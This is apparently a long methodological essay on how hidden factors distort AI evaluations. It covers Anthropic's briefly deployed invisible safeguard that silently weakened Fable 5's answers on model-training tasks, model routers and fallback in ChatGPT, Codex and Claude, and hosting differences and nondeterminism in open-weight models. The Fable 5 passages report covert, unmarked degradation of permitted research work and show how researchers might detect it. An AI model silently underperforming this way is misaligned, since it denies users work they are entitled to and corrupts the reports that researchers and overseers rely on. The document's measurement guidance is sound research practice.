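Hidden limits are especially damaging to evaluations. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of them about training large models, and the unrestricted model would solve 80 percent of both those 20 and the rest. If a hidden limit lowers its success on the 20 tasks to 50 percent, the overall score falls from 80 to 74 percent. The researcher would report 74 percent as the model's ability and could not tell which answers the limit had weakened.

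*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in the original card Anthropic predicted minimal effects on behavior outside frontier model development and wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully". Outsiders could not check this directly because nothing marked the affected replies. Anthropic found that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, though the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

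Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card to describe a visible safeguard that passes flagged requests to an Opus model in the apps. The API blocks them by default and gives a reason. On 12 June, the company suspended Fable 5 because of new US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The hidden limits were probably active for only a few days, but results from tests of Fable 5 on model training in those days are suspect.

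### Visible and invisible safeguards

Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and because its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the restriction. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it must be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release it quickly with very few false positives.

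Hiding safeguards has an advantage, because an attacker who sees each block learns which attempts failed. A company that makes blocks visible may compensate by blocking a wider range of requests. When Anthropic made the safeguards visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

But Anthropic was already using visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attacker could do more immediate harm. Hiding a safeguard also makes its errors harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks so it can narrow its classifiers, but users can't report a limit they don't notice. Outsiders would then have to rely on the company's estimate that false positives were rare.

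A visible block is usually less of a problem for research than a weakened reply. In the 100-task example, suppose a visible classifier blocked all 20 tasks about model training and 10 harmless ones. The researcher could report that 30 tasks were blocked and that the model solved 56 of the other 70, or 80 percent. The researcher would have results for fewer tasks but would not report a weakened answer as the model's best. The missing tasks could still bias a comparison if they were harder or easier than the rest.

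A hidden limit is much harder to detect. A researcher can compare a model's scores on the suspect subject with its scores on equally difficult tasks in other subjects, then do the same for a second model:

D = (A(suspect) − A(other)) − (B(suspect) − B(other))

If model A scores 50 percent on the suspect subject and 80 percent on the others, while model B scores 70 and 75, A's gap is −30 points and B's is −5, so D is −25 points. That would justify suspicion that a safeguard is affecting A's replies, but A might simply be worse at the subject. A firmer test would compare the same weights with and without the safeguard, but researchers may not have the access they need. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners.

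## Routers that choose which model answers

Some products send a blocked request to another model. This leaves no gap in the data, because the transcript contains a complete reply, but the selected model did not write it. A router can do this for safety, and it can also send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a model that reasons for longer.

### Routing by difficulty

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, `gpt-5-main`, that answered most questions, a reasoning model, `gpt-5-thinking`, for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand and which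 replies they preferred. The same prompt could therefore go to a different model a month later, even if neither model's weights had changed.

This router could easily confound a study of prompt wording. A researcher might test whether adding "think hard about this" makes ChatGPT more accurate. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI measured 46 percent accuracy for `gpt-5-main` and 55 percent for `gpt-5-thinking`, both without web search. If the phrase moved every question from the first model to the second, accuracy would rise by nine points even if the words had no effect on either model.

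ChatGPT also switched to a smaller "mini" version of the model once a user reached a usage limit, and `gpt-5-thinking-mini` answered only 22 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly. A researcher who worked through a long list of questions sorted by subject could have reached the limit partway through and wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was bad at the later subjects.

Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. The name also referred to different models in the API and in ChatGPT. OpenAI offered direct access to `gpt-5-thinking` through the API, while `gpt-5-main` generated most of the answers in ChatGPT.

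OpenAI withdrew the router in stages. In December 2025 it removed automatic routing for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which drew on WIRED's reporting. The router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Those models cost more to run and could take minutes to answer, and a source told WIRED that the delays had reduced ChatGPT's daily users.

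Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* stated that a user who selected the fast "Instant" option might get a reply from the "Thinking" option instead, and that ChatGPT might not show any sign of brief reasoning. A researcher watching the screen could therefore have missed the switch. OpenAI ended this switching for Plus and Pro on 14 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

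Whether ChatGPT can add reasoning when a user selects "Instant" now depends on the plan. On Business accounts, it can do so while "Instant" stays selected, unless the user changes a setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. With GPT-6, the same model, GPT-6 Sol, powers both "Instant" and the ordinary thinking levels, so the switch probably changes how long the model reasons, not which weights answer. On Enterprise and Edu accounts, "Instant" no longer switches to a higher thinking level except in workspaces set up for medical routing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Two colleagues who both select "Instant" could get different amounts of reasoning if one has a Business account and the other a Plus account.

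Usage limits and gradual releases can still change which model answers. OpenAI says it automatically switches users on the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking once they use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro. In early December 2026, the "Latest" option meant GPT-6.2 for accounts that had received the new menu and GPT-6 for those with the older one.

### Switching on sensitive topics

ChatGPT has also switched models because of a conversation's subject. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it considered safer. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a broader test in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Routing happened separately for each message and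 the switch was temporary, so a user who had selected GPT-4o could get one reply from GPT-5 in the middle of a conversation.

The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not announce these switches, though Turley said it would name the active model if a user asked. Asking is an awkward check for a researcher because it adds a turn to the conversation. ChatGPT also routed each message separately, so the model that answered the question might not have written the previous reply.

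Users who tested the system found that it also redirected harmless emotional messages, as well as questions about the model's persona or awareness. OpenAI did not publish the rules, so these tests are only a rough guide to what triggered a switch. If the users were right, a researcher who asked GPT-4o in the app whether it was conscious could have recorded another model's answer. The same routing may have affected the ChatGPT-4o conversations that Kirgis and colleagues collected.

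The model that received messages showing distress changed within weeks. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, from October 2025, explains that the router had been sending these messages to reasoning models and would now send them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected automatic mode or a model without reasoning. In December, free and Go users lost this safety routing along with the rest of the router. OpenAI justified the change by citing the better safety scores of its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant. A study that ran from September to December on how ChatGPT responds to distress could thus have covered three different arrangements.

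It is unclear how much of this routing remains. When OpenAI stopped switching models by difficulty for Plus and Pro in September 2026, it said ChatGPT could still switch for safety. OpenAI repeated this on its help page in October but had removed the sentence by early December. On Enterprise and Edu accounts, older models may still route requests for safety or for personal finance features.

### Flagged requests in Codex

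Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. With GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI began sending some high-risk cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A two-stage automatic monitor, similar to the classifiers described earlier, helps select these requests.

The monitor also flags requests it should not. In OpenAI's test of the second stage, only 37.1 percent of the flagged prompts and 24.1 percent of the flagged replies belonged to the categories it was meant to detect. OpenAI had filled the test with borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed, so these rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. But security benchmarks also contain many borderline tasks, so a weaker model might answer some of the harmless ones.

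OpenAI also tracks an account's risk over time, and people who often use high-risk cybersecurity functions must verify their identity to keep full access. Someone who runs a benchmark of hundreds of security tasks might look like such a user and could lose access to the stronger capabilities partway through.

### Claude's fallback, step by step

Anthropic calls its version fallback. This is the system that passed flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how this works in the apps for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5:

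1. A classifier flags a request, and the software blocks the selected model from answering it or from finishing its answer.
2. The app sends the same request to a less capable model in the same conversation.
3. The app displays a notice about the switch and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it.
4. The model menu stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation, unless the user changes it back.

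Switching back to the original model may not help for long, because the flagged text stays in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the message, but then the researcher is no longer using the original prompt. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

The second model depends on both the first model and the subject.

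| Flagged subject | Opus 5 selected | Opus 5.5 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Developing frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Suppose a researcher uses the app to compare Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 on virology questions. Whenever the classifier flags a question sent to Opus 5.5, Opus 5 writes the reply, so on those questions the researcher is comparing Opus 5 with itself. The label would reveal this, but a researcher who copies only the text of each reply will lose the label.

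The fourth step can give a small block rate a large effect. If a classifier flags 1 percent of turns at random and nobody changes the model back, the second model will write about 22 percent of replies across 50-turn conversations.

### Fallback through the API

Fallback is off by default in the API, so a blocked request returns the refusal code described earlier. To turn it on, the developer adds a `fallbacks` setting, which is either "default", to let Anthropic choose the second model, or a list of up to three models to try in order. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* limits which models a request can fall back to. For example, a request to Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, while one to Sonnet 5.5 can fall back only to Sonnet 5.

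Bricken and colleagues warn that the setting must be included in each request because there is no switch for a whole account or session, and that code that retries a request or continues after a tool call often builds its own requests and omits the setting. A study with this fault would record some blocked prompts as refusals and others as answers from a second model. In a system with several agents, only the agent whose request was blocked changes model, so one agent may run on Opus 4.8 while the others stay on Fable 5.

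If the second model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal, so a researcher who sends requests quickly may record more refusals than one who sends the same requests slowly.

After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, provided they also have fallback turned on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It stores the decision as a hash, a short code computed from the earlier text of the conversation, and applies it across the organization. A colleague who replays the same conversation within the hour might therefore reach the second model without a new block. Repeated trials would then not be independent.

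Bricken and colleagues advise researchers to attribute each reply to the model that answered, not the one they requested. The response's `model` field normally names the model that answered. The most reliable record is `usage.iterations`, which lists every attempt and marks one by a second model as `fallback_message`. The reply also contains a marker where one model takes over from another, but sticky turns don't have it because no model was blocked on that turn. If `stop_reason` is still "refusal", the second model did not complete a reply. A classifier may have blocked it too, or it may never have run, for example because it had reached its rate limit.

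A reply can contain text from two models. With streaming, the API sends text as the model produces it. If a classifier stops the first model partway through, the second model continues from the unfinished text, but the opening event of the stream still names the first model. Without streaming, the API discards the unfinished text and the second model starts again. A study that uses streaming can therefore get a reply written by both models, while a study that doesn't can get one written by the second model alone, even with the same prompt and the same block.

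The research software Inspect records both the requested model and the one that answered, and counts the fallbacks for each test item, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. If fallback is off, a blocked item typically scores zero unless the researcher sets Inspect to report refusals as errors.

Leaving fallback off is better for a study of one model, because a missing answer is easier to handle than another model's answer. There is more reason to turn it on when studying what people get from Claude's apps.

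### What mixing does to a comparison

If a router sends prompts to several models, the replies follow a mixture of those models' behavior:

P(y | x) = Σₖ rₖ(x) × pₖ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible reply, rₖ(x) is the chance that the prompt goes to model k, and pₖ(y | x) is the chance that model k gives that reply. The sum runs over all the models. The same model at a different reasoning level can count as a separate "model", and so can a pair of models that write one reply together.

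Suppose model A flatters the user in 40 percent of replies and model B in 10 percent, whatever the topic. The router sends 30 percent of emotional prompts to B and 5 percent of neutral ones.

| | Emotional prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery from model A | 70% × 40% = 28% | 95% × 40% = 38% |
| Flattery from model B | 30% × 10% = 3% | 5% × 10% = 0.5% |
| Observed flattery | 31% | 38.5% |

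Neither model flatters people less when they are emotional, but a researcher who believed that A wrote every reply would report that A does. The router alone produces the 7.5-point gap, which equals the difference in routing (25 points) times the difference between the models (30 points).

Repeating the study makes the mistake more convincing. With 100 prompts per topic, the standard error of the gap is about 6.7 points, so a careful researcher would attribute the result to chance. With 10,000 prompts per topic, the standard error is about 0.67 points, and the gap is eleven times that size. More data reduces random error, but the estimate converges on 7.5 points rather than the true difference of zero, because the router sends the same kinds of prompts to the same models each time.

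Random routing would do less harm here than routing that depends on the prompt, because it would not vary with the topics the researcher is comparing. If the router sent 20 percent of all prompts to B regardless of topic, the observed rate would be 34 percent for both topics. That would understate model A's rate, but the comparison would correctly show no difference between topics.

Routing can also hide a real effect. Suppose A flatters in 50 percent of its replies to emotional prompts and 40 percent of its replies to neutral ones, while B stays at 10 percent for both. With the original routing, the observed rates are 38 and 38.5 percent, so A's ten-point difference almost disappears.

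Fallback can produce a false trend in the same way. If A is the first model and B the second in the 50-turn conversations where a classifier flags 1 percent of turns, the observed rate of flattery would fall from about 40 percent on the first turn to 28 percent on the last. This would look like drift, even though neither model's behavior had changed.

The size of the error a router introduces depends on how much the models differ. In OpenAI's tests of sycophancy before the GPT-5 launch, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, `gpt-5-main` 0.052 and `gpt-5-thinking` 0.040. With the routing shares from the example, switching between the two GPT-5 models would create a false gap of only 0.003. Switching from GPT-4o to `gpt-5-main` would create a gap of about 0.023, nearly eight times as large.

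If every reply has a reliable label, the researcher can analyze each model's replies separately. In the flattery example, this would recover the rates of 40 percent for A and 10 percent for B on both topics. Separating replies by label works less well when a classifier checks A's reply before deciding whether to block it. A's finished replies are then only those the classifier allowed, so A will look more cautious than it is. Sending the same prompts directly to B shows how B behaves on all of them, but it can't recover the blocked replies that A would have finished. Where there are no labels, as with ChatGPT's safety routing in 2025, researchers can only look for signs of a second model in the replies.

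## The same open weights served by different providers

Researchers can avoid hidden switches between models by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. But the largest open models need several expensive processors, so many researchers send requests to a provider that hosts the weights. The provider decides how to store the weights, how to format the prompt, what the default settings are and how long a reply can be. Any of these choices can change the results, even though the model's name stays the same.

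### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4, so quantization lets a provider use fewer processors.

Four bits can represent 16 values. Suppose these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. Software replaces each weight w with the nearest value:

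ŵ = s × round(w / s)

With a step s of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.1 × round(3.7) = 0.4, an error of 0.03. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so over the same range the step would be about 0.006 and the error at most 0.003. Real methods usually use a separate step for each small group of weights, so that one very large weight doesn't make the step coarse for all the others.

The model multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products, so errors in the weights add up too. If 10,000 weights were each off by 0.03 in the same direction and every input were 1, the sum would be off by 300. In practice some errors are positive and others negative, and if they are independent, the typical total is only about 3. Later layers take in these errors and add their own, which slightly shifts the final scores of the possible next tokens.

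A small change in token scores matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose quantization lowers the score of "promising" by 0.1 and raises that of "risky" by 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the model still picks "promising" if the original scores were 2 and 1. If they were 2 and 1.95, it picks "risky" instead and generates the rest of the reply based on that word.

Long replies contain more near-ties. If quantization changed one token in a thousand, about 5 percent of 50-token replies and more than 99 percent of 5,000-token replies would contain at least one changed token. Many of these changes would be harmless, since a model can word the same answer in different ways.

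*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) suggests that changes in how a model is served are more likely to alter its behavior when it is heavily quantized. An agent worked through 80 tasks twice, first without and then with a cache that reuses calculations for text shared between requests. The model, settings and order of requests were the same in both runs. Turning on the cache changed the agent's course in 36.2 percent of tasks at 16 bits and 75 percent at 4 bits. In a simpler test with one reply per task, the cache changed individual outcomes but not overall accuracy.

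Providers can also quantize the attention cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the serving software doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the conversation, and the model uses it for every new token, so errors there are a particular concern in long exchanges. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from Kimi's developer Moonshot AI, recommends testing providers on long mathematics problems because short benchmarks can miss cache bugs and damage from quantization.

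Whether a 4-bit model is a degraded copy depends on whether its developer intended a higher precision. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, hosts open models at the precision their developers recommend, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, that is 4 bits for a large part of the model and 16 bits for the rest. For GLM-5.2, it is 8 bits.

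### Faulty templates and tool calls in Kimi K2

Hosts can also change a model's behavior by formatting its input incorrectly. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts. Moonshot sells access to its own API, so it benefits when customers distrust other hosts, but it also published a test that anyone can run. The test sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the model's tool calls with those from Moonshot's API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

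An engineer ran this test on K2 with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and described the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Each row of the table covers about 4,000 requests.

| Setup | Tool calls attempted | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, before the fixes | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | About 1,000 |

Most of the missing calls came from an error in the chat template. vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the prompt ended right after the user's message. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. Separately, vLLM converted empty messages into a different data format, which the template printed into the prompt as stray code.

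The code vLLM uses to read tool calls was also too strict. K2 sometimes labeled a call in a slightly different format from the official one, particularly when earlier messages contained such labels, and vLLM then discarded the whole call. A researcher who tested K2 before these repairs would have concluded that it rarely used tools, even though the weights were official.

After the repairs, more than 300 calls were still invalid, including some to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents such calls by restricting which tokens the model can generate. It also corrects the labels in earlier messages before the model reads them. The official API's perfect record is therefore partly due to Moonshot's product layers, and another host can do worse without having damaged the weights.

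### Ignored settings and short limits

Some hosts differ only in the settings they apply. Moonshot investigated odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking and traced many of them to incorrect sampling settings. It then made its own API enforce a temperature of 1 and a top_p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons. If two hosts have different default temperatures, comparing them can show what looks like a difference between models. Researchers can prevent this by setting the temperature explicitly.

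But a host may ignore a setting even when the researcher specifies it. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested hosts of gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, with 32 runs per host at high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) recorded the median scores on 15 August and five days later. The last column below comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and uses a newer, broader index. On this index, 100 percent means a host matches the company's own deployment of the official weights.

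| Host | AIME, 15 August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Accuracy index, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% | 78% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed | Not listed |

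Azure scored low because its older version of vLLM ignored the requested reasoning effort and used medium for every request. Azure fixed this, and its score rose by 13.3 points within days. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score, although its makers had advertised that their models keep the original accuracy. Parasail's gap of 3.3 points amounts to one problem.

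The last column isn't directly comparable with the other two because it averages three different tests. Still, hosts that scored well in 2025 did not reliably score well in 2026. Amazon had the lowest score on the 20 August 2025 chart and the highest on the later index.

Length limits can do as much damage as ignored settings. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August, it found that some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning. On difficult academic questions, the hosts with the strictest limits scored at most half as high as the reference deployment. A short context window causes a similar problem when a long document does not fit.

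### How common large differences are

Most hosts come close to the reference on accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 endpoints for six open models and gives equal weight to tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. It found that 24 endpoints scored significantly below the reference, while chance alone would produce only two or three such results at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For gpt-oss-120b, eight of 15 hosts scored 98 percent or higher, and the lowest scored 78 percent.

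The other 79 endpoints don't necessarily match the reference. The margin of error averaged about 4.3 points in either direction, so the index could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

The results for GLM-5.2 suggest that careful 8-bit serving changes accuracy very little. The reference deployment uses eight bits, and Artificial Analysis found that two endpoints labeled 8-bit scored 98 and 99 percent of its result. Three endpoints labeled 4-bit scored 73, 98 and 100 percent, and one with no precision label scored 75 percent. Poor quantization, a short output limit or something else could explain the 73 percent score, but the other two 4-bit scores show that four bits need not reduce accuracy much.

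Errors outside the weights can be much larger. Before the repairs, vLLM produced only 17 percent as many valid tool calls as Moonshot's API. In August 2026, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on the tool-calling test, compared with 37 percent for the reference, because they read and formatted the calls differently. The lowest-scoring endpoints for gpt-oss-120b and GLM-5.2 wrote about half as many tokens as the reference, which suggests output limits or reduced reasoning. Researchers who find a large gap between hosts should check the template, the tool-call software and the length of the replies before blaming quantization.

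### Gateways that spread requests over providers

A gateway such as OpenRouter may send successive requests for the same model to different providers. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) describes an assistant that runs through OpenRouter and has handled millions of messages. A request for DeepSeek V4 Flash could go to any of about 20 companies.

OpenRouter publishes scores for each provider, and Moustafa recorded those for a single version of this model on 7 September 2026. DeepSeek's own endpoint scored 90.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 81.3 percent on a tool-calling test about airline bookings. DigitalOcean's endpoint scored 75.3 and 58.4 percent on the same tests. Most hosts were within a few points of DeepSeek on the science questions but five to seven points below it on tool calling. Sail Research scored only 70.8 percent on the science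 questions, but its 75.2 percent on tool calling was typical of the hosts, so a check on one kind of task may miss a fault that affects another.

Mixing providers can create a false effect, just as a router that mixes models can. Suppose a researcher tests one prompt on Monday, when the gateway sends 10 percent of requests to DigitalOcean and the rest to DeepSeek, and another prompt on Tuesday, when it sends half to each. Given the GPQA scores above, accuracy would fall from about 89 to 83 percent even if the two prompts worked equally well.

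The mix of providers could easily change from day to day because gateways often choose them by price or speed. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests through AI Ping, a Chinese routing service that employs several of them. They calculated that routing cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B by 37.8 percent compared with official prices. They caution that this doesn't show the cheaper hosts' replies were equally good.

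Li and colleagues also found that when a request failed, some hosts returned an empty reply and marked it as a success, so a server fault can be as easy to miss in the data as a classifier's block.

People who run large comparisons can't always remove these differences. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026) is a website where people compare replies from different models. Its team tries to avoid heavily quantized versions but warns that some providers, particularly those it reaches through OpenRouter, may serve them without disclosing it. Some of the visitors' preferences could therefore reflect differences between hosts rather than the models themselves.

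### Behavior that accuracy scores miss

A host can match the reference on accuracy and still differ in other ways. *QuantiBias* (2026) tested models from five families on eight benchmarks, quantizing them from 16 bits per weight to as few as about one. Refusals and scores on multiple-choice bias tests didn't change, but those tests don't measure the bias a model expresses when it writes freely. Quantization could increase that bias without affecting the standard scores.

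The paper attributes this to how quantizers select the weights to store most accurately. Many do this by running sample text through the model. If the sample contains nothing related to social bias, the quantizer has no basis for preserving the weights that limit it. Letting the models reason before answering halved the bias in a Qwen model's open-ended replies but made no difference for a Gemma model.

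One bit per weight is far below the precision of the 4-bit and 8-bit endpoints above, so researchers can't infer from these results how much bias an ordinary host adds. But the results do show that an unchanged refusal rate isn't evidence that quantization left a model's other social behavior unchanged.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) includes AIME scores for four models before and after one method of 4-bit quantization. A reasoning model based on Qwen fell from 51.7 to 46.7 percent, while one based on Llama rose from 31.7 to 32.5. The ordinary Qwen model fell from 11.7 to 8.3 percent, and the ordinary Llama model from 0.8 to zero. AIME has so few problems that even the five-point drop could be due to chance. The ordinary Llama model also started so close to zero that its score could barely fall, however much quantization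 harmed its reasoning.

### What a researcher can control

The easiest precaution is to pin the provider, which means telling the gateway to use one named host without substituting another. A provider can have more than one endpoint for the same model, so the researcher should pin the endpoint too. In Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, DeepInfra's two endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 97 and 84 percent, and the faster one scored lower. Even a pinned host can change its software during the study.

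Researchers can also ask the provider what precision it uses for the weights and the attention cache. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 17 endpoints, only six of which have a precision label. Their context windows range from 262,000 to about a million tokens across all 17, so length limits are worth asking about too.

Hosting the model gives the researcher the most control, although it can be expensive. Artificial Analysis used eight Nvidia B200 processors for each of its reference deployments of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, and it publishes the commands it used, which others can copy. The vLLM case shows that official weights and popular software alone aren't enough. The engineer behind it recommends inspecting the exact tokens that reach the model, which most hosted APIs don't allow.

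Whichever route they choose, researchers can run a short check before the main study. They can use Moonshot's test for Kimi K2 and OpenAI's compatibility test for gpt-oss. For other models, they can send a few dozen of their own prompts to both the host and the developer's API, then compare the length of the replies, the tool calls and the reasons the replies ended. They can also apply statistical tests to the wording of many replies to assess whether two endpoints serve the same model.

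## Different outputs at temperature zero

A researcher can use a single host, fix every setting, set the temperature to zero and still get two different replies to the same prompt. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding, so the same weights and prompt should give the same reply. In practice the tokens' scores can differ slightly between runs, because computers round as they add and serving software doesn't always add the numbers in the same order.

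### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4:

(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000 + 0.4 = 1000

1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1000 + 0.8 = 1001

In the first line, rounding removes each 0.4 separately. In the second, the two 0.4s are added before rounding, and their sum is large enough to change the result.

Models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps about three, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. BF16 values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so if software stores the final token scores in BF16, two scores in that range are either tied or differ by at least 0.0625.

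Each score depends on many long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into chunks, adds up the chunks in parallel and then combines the results, so the chunk size affects the rounding. *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post on this problem, adds the same thousand numbers twice in FP32 and gets −48.028275 with chunks of 256 and −48.028282 with chunks of 250.

### How other people's requests change a reply

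A server processes requests in batches because this is more efficient. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, often split sums differently depending on the batch size. With few requests, a kernel may divide each sum among several parts of the chip so that less of it sits idle. With many requests, each part can do a whole sum by itself. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

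Like the small errors from quantization, this difference can reverse a near-tie. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded two runs of the same question. In one, the reply continued with "know", which had a probability of 49.75 percent against 43.91 percent for "have". In the other, it continued with "have", at 46.65 percent against 46.64 percent for "know". Every later token could then differ too.

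The best-known account of the problem is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues published in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. They sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

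Horace He and colleagues argue that outputs usually differ at temperature zero because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. This affects the scores when the server lacks batch invariance, meaning that the result for one request doesn't depend on the others in its batch. Many engineers had blamed parallel hardware, because a GPU does thousands of additions at once and they may finish in an unpredictable order. He and colleagues argue that this is usually not the cause, because the kernels in a typical model rarely use operations whose result depends on which part finishes first. If a server receives exactly the same batch twice, it produces exactly the same scores. Servers that run on ordinary processors instead of GPUs can also lack batch invariance.

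Later experiments support this argument. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) ran each text through a small Qwen model twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always agreed. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions, all of them positions where the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of medical AI agents, setting the temperature to zero removed the variation between runs for three of four models on local machines. The fourth local model and a model on a commercial host still varied.

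The effect is irregular, which makes it easy to miss. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which a batch of eight changed a reply from token 58 onward, while batches of 32 and 128 left it unchanged. Repeating the test later gave a different pattern. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that texts of exactly 512 tokens produced identical scores at every batch size they tried, but at 384 tokens, batches of eight or 16 changed the gap between the two leading scores at about half of all positions. A researcher who checked only the 512-token texts would have wrongly concluded that the setup was reproducible.

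### Fixing the order, and what it costs

He and colleagues rewrote normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers. Their kernels add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, they fix the size of each chunk instead of the number of chunks. If software always makes four chunks, 1,000 earlier tokens give chunks of 250 and 1,024 give chunks of 256, so the boundaries move as the text grows. With a fixed chunk size of 256, only the last chunk changes.

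With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, but generation was slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Some of the slowdown came from unoptimized code. vLLM now offers batch-invariant serving as an optional setting.

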